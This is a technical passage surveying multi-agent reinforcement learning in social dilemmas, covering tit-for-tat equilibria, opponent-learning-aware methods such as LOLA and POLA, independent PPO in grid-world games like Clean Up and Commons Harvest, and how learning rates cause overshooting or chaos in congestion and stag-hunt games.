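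Both conditions must hold, so cooperating with tit-for-tat is at least as good as defecting when $\gamma \ge 2/3$. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses the same payoffs, gives the expected number of rounds as $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ is the chance of playing another round. An average of three rounds is therefore enough. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, needs only $\gamma \ge 1/2$ because a defector can exploit it only once.

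Mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, although published accounts disagree. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) list it as an equilibrium in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, argue that it is not one because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But tit-for-tat earns the same against tit-for-tat, 3 in every round, so it is also a best reply. Their objection does hold under a stricter standard, which requires best replies even after histories that the players would never produce. After a single stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and with $\gamma$ above 2/3 the victim would earn more by forgiving.

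### Why reciprocity doesn't form

Softmax players typically start by cooperating about half the time in every state. If a player cooperates half the time after every outcome, its choices don't depend on what its co-player did, so the co-player gets nothing in return for cooperating. Defecting is then better by 1.5 in each of the five states, just as in the one-shot game.

Suppose both players now take a natural-gradient step. The natural gradient doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so all five logit gaps shift towards defection by the same amount. If we count the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ as part of the learning rate, one update lowers cooperation from 50% to 46.3% after every outcome, the same drop as in the earlier example. The players still don't react to each other, so the same reasoning applies to every later update. With exact payoffs, they follow the path of the one-shot game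 all the way to defection.

We can work out how much reciprocity would reverse this. Suppose the co-player's next move depends only on the player's current one, and that it is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by an amount $r$. Let $q$ be the probability that the co-player cooperates now, and $p$ the probability that the player itself cooperates in the next round, whatever happens. Cooperating now costs $1 + q$. In the next round, the co-player's cooperation is worth 3 to a player that cooperates and 4 to one that defects, or $4 - p$ on average. Cooperating therefore pays if

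$$\gamma\, r\,(4 - p) > 1 + q.$$

Against tit-for-tat, with $r = p = q = 1$, this gives the threshold of 2/3 again. At even odds with $\gamma = 0.9$, the co-player would have to be 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, but at the start of training the difference is about zero. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive a simpler threshold for games where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b$. In an infinitely long game, the payoff gradient favours cooperation exactly when the co-player's $r$ exceeds $c/b$. They also find that a large population with varied learning rates can escape defection.

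Real learners differ from this picture in two ways. Random starting weights make their policies react a little to the other player's moves, but these reactions are as likely to punish cooperation as to reward it. The ordinary gradient also changes the policy fastest in the states that the players visit most. As defection spreads, the players mostly visit the state that follows mutual defection, so cooperation falls fastest there, which creates slight reciprocity as a side effect. However, even when both players almost always defect, cooperating raises a player's return at $\gamma = 0.9$ only if $r$ exceeds 0.28.

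### Experiments with memory-one learners

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in an experiment from the first version of their paper, in 2017. Two players learned memory-one policies using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that uses sampled returns. Each game ended with probability 0.05 after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. The players treated the opening round as if both had just cooperated, which the researchers chose as the most favourable start for cooperation. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The researchers varied the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and adjusted the lone cooperator's payoff so that mutual cooperation always gave the highest combined payoff.

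The players learned to cooperate reliably only when defecting against a cooperator earned a reward of 0.5, less than the 1 from mutual cooperation, which meant the game was no longer a social dilemma. They did not do so in any of the social dilemmas, although human subjects learn to cooperate in repeated games with similar parameters. The results shown used the Adam optimiser. Plain gradient steps gave similar results, but the learning speed depended more on the learning rate.

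Sampling noise can't be the main cause of defection, because players that follow exact gradients also end up defecting. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of memory-one players with a discount factor of 0.96, far above what tit-for-tat needs to sustain cooperation. The reward per round was −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, players averaged −1.98 whether they followed the exact gradient of their own return or estimated it from samples.

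### Taking the co-player's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed to change the update itself. An ordinary learner improves its return against the co-player's current policy. In their method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a player improves its return against the policy that the co-player will have after its next gradient step. For player 1, the update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \eta\,\nabla_1 V^1 + \eta\,\eta'\left(\nabla_2 V^1\right)^{\top} \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V^2,$$

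where $\eta'$ is the learning rate that player 1 assumes for player 2. The matrix $\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V^2$ describes how a change in player 1's policy would alter player 2's next step, and $\nabla_2 V^1$ how much that step matters to player 1.

The extra term pushes player 1 towards reciprocity even when neither player reacts to the other yet. If player 1 began to reward cooperation, player 2 would have more reason to cooperate, and player 1 would benefit. In the same 50-run experiment, two LOLA players averaged −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones, and mostly learned tit-for-tat.

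LOLA is not an independent learning rule. It uses the co-player's payoffs, so it isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense, and its basic form also needs the co-player's parameters. It assumes that the co-player is an ordinary gradient learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when both players use LOLA.

The result also depends on how the players' policies are parameterized. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) applied an invertible linear transformation to the five logits. The players could still represent the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in defection, particularly when the gains from cooperating were small. Kakade objected to the ordinary gradient for the same reason, that a step that is short in one set of parameters may be long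 in another.

Their proximal version, POLA, resembles the penalty form of PPO. Each player chooses the policy that maximises its return minus a penalty for diverging from its old policy, and assumes that the co-player responds with a penalised update of its own. The calculation depends only on behaviour, so the parameterisation makes no difference if each player solves its problem exactly. In practice the players take a limited number of gradient steps, so this independence is only approximate. POLA still found tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and in most runs with the transformed logits, while ordinary learners never found it. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as tit-for-tat if players earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated less than 65% of the time after a co-player's defection.

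### Extortion and mixed groups

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, asked why awareness of a co-player's learning leads to cooperation. Their learning-aware agents observe a long series of games as the co-player updates its policy, and adjust their own policies to maximise reward over the whole series. Against an ordinary learner, such an agent learns extortion. It rewards cooperation just enough that the co-player learns to cooperate, and keeps the larger share of the gains.

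When two extortionists meet, each one's policy gives the other a reason to cooperate more, so both move towards cooperation. Learning-aware agents that trained only with one another from the start could not escape mutual defection, but groups that also contained ordinary learners reached cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain that ordinary learners give the learning-aware agents a reason to learn extortion, and that these agents then learn to cooperate when they meet other extortionists. The experiments used exact gradients and 32 random seeds.

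This method requires two kinds of agent that learn at different speeds. In February 2026, a team that included three of the same researchers showed that a single kind of agent can fill both roles.

### Cooperation from a varied set of co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. These are the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues with 2 added to each. The agents' policies were recurrent neural networks, which carry information from round to round, so an agent could react to everything that had happened in the current game.

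Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy, whose five cooperation probabilities the researchers drew uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent wasn't told which kind of co-player it had, so it had to infer this from the co-player's moves.

Weis and colleagues ran the experiment with two learning algorithms:

- **Advantage actor-critic (A2C)** is a standard policy gradient with a critic and an entropy bonus. The agents that use it are independent learners.
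- **Predictive policy improvement (PPI)** is the team's own method. A network learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. The agent uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each action, and multiplies the network's predicted probability for that action by $e^{\beta Q(a)}$. The network then trains on the resulting games.

PPI's improvement step has the same exponential form as natural policy gradient, with $\beta = 0.01$ in place of the learning rate. But the simulated games and the retraining make it a different algorithm. PPI agents also started with networks already trained on 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

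With either algorithm, the agents converged to cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Co-players during training | Does the agent know who it faces? | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half learners, half fixed policies | No | Cooperation |
| Half learners, half fixed policies | Yes | Defection |
| Learners only | No other kind to distinguish | Defection |

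In the second condition, an agent received either the five probabilities of its fixed co-player or a signal that it faced another learner. All three results are averages over ten seeds. For PPI, the researchers made a second change in the learners-only condition by replacing the games used for initial training with random sequences of actions.

The argument from unresponsive co-players helps explain the pattern. Cooperating in this game lowers an agent's own score by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's rule it improves the agent's total score in a long game only if the co-player's reciprocity exceeds 1/2. If fixed policies that react only to the other player's last move were drawn uniformly, one in eight would meet this condition. (The policies in the experiment could also react to their own last move.) To score highly, an agent therefore has to test how its co-player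 responds, exploit most of the fixed policies, and cooperate with the few that reciprocate enough. Since it can't recognise another learner at the outset, it reacts to a learner's moves as well, so when two learners meet, each faces a co-player that responds to what it does.

The original obstacle returns in both conditions. If an agent knows it is facing another learner, it can keep a separate strategy for that case, and nothing forces that strategy to depend on the co-player's moves. Agents that meet only learners never need to work out who they are facing.

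### Testing the mechanism in stages

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps of their explanation separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to find a good reply within a single game. Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering its adaptation towards cooperation and taking the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. With PPI, both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

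The A2C results were less clear. The A2C extortionist earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen co-player, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, and its irregular play suggested a more complicated form of exploitation. When two A2C extortionists met, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The evidence for the full chain of steps is therefore stronger for PPI than for A2C, the standard policy gradient method, although A2C did reach cooperation in the main experiment.

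The agents' cooperation is conditional. In a snapshot from partway through training, both kinds of agent tried to extort another learner early in a game and cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed policies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

It also isn't an exact equilibrium of the 100-round game. Nothing follows the last round, so a selfish player should defect there. The moves in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so it should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this the chainstore paradox, and the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and consider that long enough for networks of this size. If two agents cooperate to the end, each earns a total of 100 and could have earned 1 more by defecting in the final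 round. The players are close to an equilibrium in payoff terms, but only because their networks don't reason backward from the last round.

Weis and colleagues prove that PPI training has a resting point if the parameters stay within a bounded, convex region and the gradients change continuously. The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a point or that the agents cooperate there.

### Do selfish learners defect?

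The A2C agents pursue only their own reward, use an ordinary policy gradient, and don't model anyone else's learning, yet they cooperate. Selfish policy-gradient learners therefore don't always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They usually do when they train only with each other and start from policies that don't respond to the co-player. The experiments of Lerer and Peysakhovich, Foerster and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues support this, as does the learners-only condition of Weis and colleagues.

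It is harder to say how often training would meet the conditions for cooperation. Weis and colleagues tuned A2C's settings for each experiment and reported results for the best ones, so they show that cooperation is reachable but not how sensitive it is to those settings. They report only one mixture of co-players, half learners and half fixed policies, with the fixed policies spread evenly over the whole range of memory-one behaviour. An agent with few reciprocators among its co-players would have less reason to learn when cooperation increases its reward.

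Neither algorithm was PPO or plain natural policy gradient. A2C is close to PPO, whose first step on each batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step. PPO agents might well cooperate under the same conditions, but the experiment doesn't test this. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend to foundation models, which are large networks that have trained on many kinds of behaviour and already adapt to what they see in their input. The agents in the experiment had recurrent networks with 128 hidden units and played one game with two actions.

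## Independent PPO in grid-world social dilemmas

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent only has to choose between two actions, but in a grid world it also has to learn how to cooperate, because keeping a river clean or leaving enough apples to regrow takes hundreds of moves. PPO agents that earn little in a grid world may have settled on mutual defection, or they may never have learned how to cooperate. Much of the evidence comes from the Coin Game, Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

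### Three games on a grid

In the Coin Game, two agents of different colours share a board with one coin, which matches the colour of one of them. Each agent sees the whole board and can step north, south, east or west. An agent earns 1 for stepping on a coin of either colour, but if the coin matches the other agent, the other agent loses 2. A new coin of random colour then appears at a random place. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) ran the game in episodes of 150 steps.

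To see the incentive, suppose that half the coins match each agent, and that two agents who both want a coin are equally likely to reach it first. An agent then earns, on average per coin:

| | Other takes only its own colour | Other takes any coin |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only its own colour | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Takes any coin | 0.75 | 0 |

Taking every coin gains an agent 0.25 whatever the other does, and costs the other agent 0.75. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, restraint pays only if it makes the other agent more restrained in return by over one third. (Altmann and colleagues give 1.5 and −0.5 for the two unequal outcomes, assuming one coin per step. An agent can't earn 1.5 per step from one coin, but the order of the payoffs is the same.)

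Clean Up has an orchard and a river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and cleaning it earns no reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for seven agents in which apples stop growing once pollution reaches 40%. An agent that cleans gives up time it could spend eating, and the extra apples go to whichever agent reaches them first. With the default settings, the river gets dirty faster than one agent can clean it, so an agent that starts cleaning alone may achieve nothing.

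In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches and again give a reward of 1 each. They regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays empty. Suppose that leaving the last apple would lead to $k$ more apples, shared equally by $n$ agents. An agent that takes it gains 1 and gives up $k/n$. With seven agents, leaving the apple is better for that agent only when $k$ is above 7, but it is better for the group whenever $k$ is above 1.

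Agents in Commons Harvest can also fire a beam at one another, and its effects vary between versions. In Altmann and colleagues' version, a hit stops the target from acting for 25 steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a version in which the shooter loses 1 unit of reward for firing and the target loses 50 when hit.

The agents' observations also vary. In the main experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, each agent's window is large enough to cover the whole map. In Clean Up, the observation has seven layers, which mark the agent itself, the other agents, apples, waste, river, walls and beams. In Commons Harvest, it is a colour image rotated to match the direction the agent faces. Agents in the Harvest game of Altmann and colleagues see only the 7 by 7 area of squares around them.

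### Typical training set-ups

In all three studies, every agent learns from its own reward with its own policy and critic.

| | Mohamed and colleagues | Willis and colleagues | Altmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | PPO | PPO | Plain policy gradient |
| Memory of earlier steps | None in the main runs | Recurrent network | None |
| Training | 5 million steps | 18 million steps per stage | 6 million (Coin Game), 10 million (Harvest) |
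| Seeds or runs | 8 | 5 | 20 |

Mohamed and colleagues use conventional PPO settings, with a discount factor of 0.99, a clip range of 0.2, four passes over each batch and an entropy coefficient of 0.01. They chose settings on three seeds, then trained again from scratch on eight others. In a separate test with 15 by 15 windows, they gave some agents a recurrent network.

The study by Altmann and colleagues uses a plain policy gradient as its baseline, not PPO. The baseline rescales the returns in each round of training to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the update unchanged. This is why changing the scale of rewards during training didn't affect the baseline. PPO with normalised advantages has much the same property, although its critic still has to learn the new scale. Altmann and colleagues report that the baseline was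 less cooperative than their own method, in which agents exchange differences in reward, but they plot the baseline's results without listing final values.

### What plain PPO reaches

Mohamed and colleagues give the clearest figures for plain PPO. The table shows the group's total reward per episode, with 95% confidence intervals, and the average reward of the lowest-earning agent. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. For comparison, the table includes PPO agents whose reward also rises with the other agents' average outcome.

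| | Clean Up, 5 agents: group | Lowest agent | Commons Harvest, 7 agents: group | Lowest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 248 ± 198 | 5.4 | 211 ± 2 | 27.9 |
| PPO that also values the others' outcomes | 1,530 ± 289 | 0.0 | 657 ± 86 | 0.6 |

In Clean Up, plain PPO agents rarely cleaned, and their total varied greatly between seeds. In Commons Harvest, the result was almost the same every time. The agents ate their apples at step 46 on average, so they stripped the map early in the episode.

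A higher group total doesn't always mean everyone benefits. In the second row's Commons Harvest runs, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and the other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what a plain PPO agent earned. This is closer to a monopoly than to the mutual cooperation in the definition of a social dilemma.

One of the study's controls suggests that incentives don't fully explain the figure of 211. It adds to each agent's reward at each step a multiple of a fading total of that agent's own past rewards, with no term for the other agents. Over a long episode this multiplies the value of every apple by about the same factor, so the agent should prefer the same policies as before. Yet the group total rose to 302 ± 64, and the lowest agent earned 31.2. Selfish PPO agents in this game can therefore reach different outcomes under the same incentive, depending on how it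 is expressed in the training signal.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast software suite for such games, compared PPO agents that each received their own reward with agents that all received the group's total:

| Game | Own reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |

In the Coin Game, a coin adds 1 to the group total if its owner collects it and subtracts 1 if the other agent does. The selfish agents collected about 101 coins of their own colour, so their total of 39 implies that they also collected about 62 of each other's colour. That makes about 163 coins, almost exactly as many as the agents with a common reward collected. The selfish agents had evidently learned to collect coins, and their total was low because they took each other's.

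The total of 0 in Clean Up is harder to interpret, since agents that never clean never learn what cleaning does. Guo and colleagues' published training curves also come from agents that share one network, so the curves are weaker evidence about separate learners than Mohamed and colleagues' results.

### How much reward the agents must share

Willis and colleagues measured how strong the temptation to defect is by changing the rewards. Each of the $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

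$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The agents are fully selfish at $s = 1$ and all maximise the group's total at $s = 1/n$. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which the agents still cooperate fully, so a low level means a strong temptation to defect.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, one agent first learns to play alone, and the researchers then add others one at a time, with every agent selfish, until the game is full. This lets the agents learn to move, harvest and clean before they have to play with many others. In Clean Up, they start from a policy that can already clean, which the researchers obtained by capping pollution at 40% so that any cleaning made some apples grow. In the second stage, the researchers lower $s$ step by step and continue training. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies. If even these agents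 switch to cooperation, learning probably leads to cooperation from most starting points.

During pretraining in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five seeds, and the resource collapsed only with five to seven agents. This fits the calculation above, in which an agent's share of the lost regrowth falls as the group grows. Testing only seven agents would not have shown that selfish PPO agents can sustain a shared resource.

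The next table shows the average group reward once the agents began to share, for the values of $s$ near the threshold. The second column converts $s$ into how much more an agent values its own reward than the same reward for one other agent.

| Share kept, $s$ | Own reward counts | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 times as much | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 times | 540 | 4,173 |
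| 0.25 | 2 times | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues defined the self-interest level as the largest $s$ whose average was not statistically worse than the best one. They put it between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The reward makes a clear jump in Commons Harvest but rises gradually in Clean Up, where the threshold depends on the statistical test. At $s = 0.29$ in Clean Up, the p-value was 0.06, which counts as worse under the study's cut-off of 0.1. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest.

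The thresholds also depend on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate at values of $s$ slightly above these ranges, though more slowly. Agents that remained fully selfish didn't learn to cooperate from this start either.

Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of exchange to their own versions and found different thresholds. On the open Harvest map, total reward was 283 when an agent's own reward counted twice as much as another's, below the 420 for a common reward. In Clean Up, the same degree of sharing gave 1,780, more than the 970 for a common reward. A fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and lets it rely on the others' work. The common-reward score is therefore an imperfect measure of the best the group could do.

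We can predict the threshold for the Coin Game. Let $w$ be the weight an agent puts on the other's reward relative to its own. Taking the other agent's coin is worth $1 - 2w$ and leaving it for its owner is worth $w$, so leaving it is better when $w$ exceeds 1/3. Guo and colleagues measured a total of 93 at $w = 0.25$ and 162 at $w = 0.5$, consistent with this prediction.

### Low reward without a defecting equilibrium

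Externality Mushrooms, a third game that Willis and colleagues studied, shows that a low score can be misleading. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2 split equally among all five agents, or 0.4 each. The game looks like a social dilemma, and when all five PPO agents trained together from the start, they ate almost only red mushrooms.

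Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones leads the others to eat more green ones later, and it receives part of that reward. Willis and colleagues found that an agent would generally have earned more for itself by switching to the policies that favoured green. PPO did not learn these policies because the benefit arrives many steps after the action, but it did learn them when the researchers added agents one at a time. The low reward was a failure of learning, and sharing rewards did not increase the pretrained agents' total reward.

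Exploration can fail in a similar way in Clean Up, because from a random start an agent would have to clean for many steps in a row before any apple grew. The pretrained agents of Willis and colleagues already knew how to clean. In a recorded run, three of them cleaned at the start of the episode while still fully selfish, left to eat when apples appeared, and came back when pollution had stopped the growth. The total of 0 in the experiment of Guo and colleagues is therefore plausibly due in part to a failure to discover cleaning. It could also be an equilibrium, because apples in their version grow only if at least three agents follow the cooperative policy, so an agent that started cleaning alone might gain nothing.

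The outcome also depends on how long the agents train. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which Harvest agents first explored, then overharvested until rewards collapsed, and finally learned to remove rivals with the beam. This left few enough active agents for the apples to regrow, although no agent had learned restraint. An experimenter who stopped training when rewards collapsed would have taken the collapse for the final outcome.

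Cooperation can also be harder or easier to learn than defection. Leibo and colleagues showed this with deep Q-learning, a neural-network form of Q-learning. In their hunting game, Wolfpack, cooperation means coordinating with a partner, and agents with larger networks defected less. In Gathering, where agents compete for apples, defection means aiming a beam at a moving rival, and agents with larger networks defected more. So behaviour may change with network size because of what the agents are able to learn, even when their incentives stay the same.

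### Testing whether a population is at equilibrium

The most direct test of whether trained policies form a Nash equilibrium is to copy them, freeze all but one, and train the remaining agent on its own reward. That agent's environment no longer changes, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If its average reward rises on new episodes, the original policies were not a Nash equilibrium, and the rise is a lower bound on the Nash gap.

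If the reward doesn't rise, the result is less informative, because PPO may have failed to find a better policy, as it did with the mushrooms. It helps to retrain from several starting points, including random weights, the agent's current policy and a policy from a cooperative group. The experimenter should also repeat the test for each agent, since agents with separate networks can have different opportunities to gain.

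Willis and colleagues instead swapped whole policies in and out, and plotted the result as a Schelling diagram. They took one set of policies as cooperators and another as defectors, and formed groups with every possible number of each. Let $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ be the average reward of a cooperator and a defector when $x$ of their co-players cooperate, in the notation of *OpenSocialJax* (2026). Comparing the two at the same $x$ shows which policy is better for an agent, given what the others do. In a group of $n$:

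- If $D(0) > C(0)$, no agent gains by leaving a group of defectors for the cooperative policy.
- If $C(n-1) > D(n-1)$, no agent gains by leaving a group of cooperators for the defecting policy.

A social dilemma resembles a stag hunt when both hold, and a prisoner's dilemma when defecting is better at every $x$.

Two diagrams of Commons Harvest differ on whether defecting always pays more. Willis and colleagues found that it did, averaging over 225 episodes for each group. Guo and colleagues, using 30 episodes, found that on the open map an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. The two teams used different maps and trained their cooperators differently. Guo and colleagues used agents trained with a common reward, while Willis and colleagues used agents that kept 29% of their own reward during training.

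A Schelling diagram compares only the policies the experimenter includes. Guo and colleagues report the same stag-hunt pattern for the Coin Game, where the calculation above gives a prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that never retaliates, an agent could get more reward than a pure cooperator by following the cooperative policy and also picking up the partner's coins whenever they were within easy reach. The defectors in the diagram had learned alongside other defectors and apparently weren't good at exploiting a cooperator. Mutual cooperation can therefore look stable in a diagram even when a retrained agent would learn to exploit it.

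With two agents, the diagram reduces to the payoff table that Leibo and colleagues introduced for grid worlds. They trained peaceful and aggressive policies under different conditions, matched them at random, and averaged the rewards. Altmann and colleagues did something similar for a two-agent version of Harvest. They measured about 0.3 each for mutual cooperation and 0.06 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it got 0.9 and the other got −0.01. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but they violate the requirement that $2R > T + S$, since 0.6 is less than 0.89, so the pair earns more in total when one agent disables the other and harvests alone.

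Willis and colleagues similarly found that seven agents, even after learning to cooperate, together earned less than one agent with the whole map to itself. An experimenter therefore needs to know who collected the apples, as well as how many were collected, before calling a Harvest population cooperative.

### Public goods on a lattice

PPO has also been applied to a much simpler spatial game whose equilibrium is easy to calculate. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 40,000 agents in fixed positions on a 200 by 200 grid. Each group consists of an agent and its four neighbours, so every agent belongs to five overlapping groups. In every round, an agent contributes either 1 to each of its groups or nothing. The game multiplies each group's pool by $r$ and divides it equally among the five members.

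A contribution of 1 returns $r/5$ to the contributor, so contributing lowers an agent's payoff in each round when $r$ is below 5 and raises it when $r$ is above 5. In 50 trials at each value of $r$, plain PPO ended with everyone defecting below 5 and everyone cooperating above 5. This is what selfish agents should do in the one-round game, though Yang and colleagues treat it as a limitation of plain PPO.

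However, all 40,000 agents share a single policy network and a single critic, so they are not independent learners. Each agent feeds in its own history and its neighbours' contributions, and every update changes all the agents together. That helps to explain why runs ended with either everyone or no one cooperating. The result is weak evidence of what 40,000 separately trained networks would do, or of how the seven separate networks in Commons Harvest behave.

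Yang and colleagues' method trains the network at $r = 5$ for 1,000 iterations and then lowers $r$. At $r = 4$, about 78% of the trials ended in full cooperation, compared with none for plain PPO. Full cooperation isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because each agent earns 15 when everyone contributes, and one that stopped contributing would earn 16.

There are at least two possible explanations. The shared policy may be stuck because it hardly ever samples a defection. Or the policy may react to the neighbours' past contributions, so that a defector would lose more later than it gained at first. Retraining could distinguish these explanations, but the experimenter would first have to give one agent its own network, because no agent can deviate alone with a shared network.

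## How learning rates change the equilibrium reached

Learning rates can affect whether players reach a Nash equilibrium and which one they reach, although the payoffs alone determine which policies form an equilibrium. If all players share one rate, a large value can make them overshoot the equilibrium. If two players have different rates, the ratio can determine which of them crosses a critical threshold first. In a large population, varied rates can preserve behaviour that a uniform rate would eliminate.

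### When steps are too large

Suppose two drivers choose between two identical routes, and each driver's cost is half the number of drivers on the chosen route, so 0.5 when alone and 1 when sharing. This is a congestion game, and all such games are potential games. If the other driver takes route A with probability $y$, route A costs $y - \tfrac12$ more on average than route B. One natural-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes a driver's logit gap between A and B by $-\eta(y - \tfrac12)$.

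The table shows how often each driver takes route A if both start at 40%.

| Update | Learning rate 1 | Learning rate 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 42.4% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 45.7% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 83.9% |

Both drivers see that route A is less busy and become more likely to choose it. With a learning rate of $\eta = 10$, they shift so far that A becomes the busier route, and they then overshoot in the other direction. When their probabilities of choosing A are near 50%, each update multiplies the distance from 50% by $1 - \eta/4$, so they settle there only if $\eta$ is below 8. The step-size limits in the convergence proofs for potential games rule out this overshooting.

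Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that with a rate of 10 the drivers end up in a cycle of two policies from almost every shared starting policy. In one they take route A about 14.5% of the time, and in the other about 85.5%. (They write the update as multiplying each probability by $(1-\epsilon)^{\text{cost}}$, which is the same rule with $\eta = -\ln(1-\epsilon)$.)

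In a second example, one route costs 0.25 per driver on it and the other 0.35. With a learning rate of 40, Palaiopanos and colleagues found a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule on an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length, as well as uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Their definition of chaos requires both properties.

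These results hold only if both drivers start with exactly the same policy. If they don't, each update widens the difference between their logit gaps by $\eta$ times the difference between their probabilities of taking route A. Starting from 40% and 41% with a learning rate of 10, the drivers take route A 0.4% and 99.6% of the time after five updates, so they have reached an equilibrium with one driver on each route. The cycle is therefore a better model of one network controlling both players, which keeps their policies identical, than of two separate learners.

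Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied a linear version of the rule, which multiplies each probability by $1 - \epsilon \times \text{cost}$. They proved that in every congestion game, this version lowers the expected potential at every update until it reaches a fixed point. Lower is better here because the potential is built from costs. The players can have different rates, as long as the multiplying factors stay positive. In the two-driver example with the same $\epsilon$, the linear rule moves the drivers from 40% almost exactly to 50% in one update. Natural policy gradient corresponds to the exponential version, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

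In congestion games with very many players, even a moderate learning rate can be too large. In the two-route model in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), costs grow with the size of the population, so doubling the population has the same effect as doubling the learning rate in the exponent. Chaos can occur when the product of population size and learning rate is large enough. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) finds that letting players adjust their rates during learning doesn't remove the chaos.

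Discounting old payoffs can prevent chaos under some conditions, according to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*. An entropy bonus also discounts old payoffs, but in the two-driver example it worsens the overshoot by changing the factor from $1 - \eta/4$ to $1 - \eta/4 - \eta\tau$.

### A shared rate can also select the equilibrium

In the stag hunt, overshooting can change which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose player 1 initially hunts stag with probability 90% and player 2 with probability 65%. The table gives both probabilities after each natural-gradient update.

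| Update | Both rates 4 | Both rates 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, 65% | 90%, 65% |
| 1 | 65%, 95% | 55%, 97% |
| 2 | 98%, 79% | 99%, 40% |
| 3 | 99%, 99% | 9%, 99% |
| 4 | Both above 99.9% | 92%, 0.02% |
| 5 | Both above 99.9% | Both below 1% |

At a learning rate of 4, the players swap sides of the 75% threshold once and then both end up above it. At a rate of 5, they keep swapping until both fall below it. These rates are 40 and 50 times the 0.1 used in most of the earlier examples, but keeping the rate at 0.1 and multiplying the payoffs by 40 or 50 would have the same effect.

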